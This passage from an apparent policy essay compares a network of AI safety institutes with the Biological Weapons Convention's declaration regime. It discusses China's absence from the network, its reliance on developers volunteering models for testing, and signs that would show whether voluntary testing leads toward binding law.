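China's absence from the Network, which Adan and colleagues raised before the first meeting, could cause difficulties later. The BWC instead aimed to include everyone and had 189 parties in December 2025, including China since 1984, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). But including everyone lets a few states block all the others at its meetings. The Network probably completed its first best-practice document in 20 months partly because no rival government took part. China may ask to revise the document's methods before it accepts results from them.

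The institutes' testing methods depend on a cooperative developer that supplies the right model and does not hide another. The BWC's declarations began as a way for states to be open with one another, and 39 years later they still cannot be used to check whether a state is lying. Institutes that have built their software and years of comparable results around voluntary testing may also be reluctant to start again.

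Wilkinson and colleagues, who want to strengthen the institutes, share part of this concern. They warn that recent efforts, including non-binding codes, may reflect the political deadlock without changing it. The critics' points are a good reason to change the Network's work, but not to close it, since that would lose the trained people and make testing depend entirely on companies' consent. Its members could begin with exercises in which one side is assigned to cheat.

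### Signs that would tell the two apart

Several developments would show which way the Network is going.

| What to watch | If the Network is helping | If it is hindering | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Governments turn them into law | Companies drop them without consequences | The EU can enforce its rules; the main US proposals are not law |
| Access to models | Tests continue during a dispute | Tests stop when a company or government objects | Britain lost access for 17 days in September |
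| Joint exercises | Members try to catch a false declaration | Members only compare scores | The three published exercises tested models |
| China | Chinese testers join while methods are still open | Members settle the methods first | China is outside |
| Use in diplomacy | Governments cite the results as a reason to negotiate | Governments cite the Network as a reason to wait | The Paris signatories gave it no part in compliance |

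The number of members or exercises in a network of AI safety institutes would be a poor guide to whether it is becoming a treaty-based testing body. Participation in the BWC's declarations grew from 12 states that submitted them regularly to more than 100 submitting in a single year, but this growth did not lead to the appointment of any inspectors.

A refusal would be much more informative. A developer may eventually refuse to let an institute test a worrying model. If the government then makes the test compulsory, voluntary testing will have prepared the way for law, because testers will know what access to demand. If the institute quietly tests an older model instead and reports another successful year of cooperation, critics of the voluntary approach will have a strong case.
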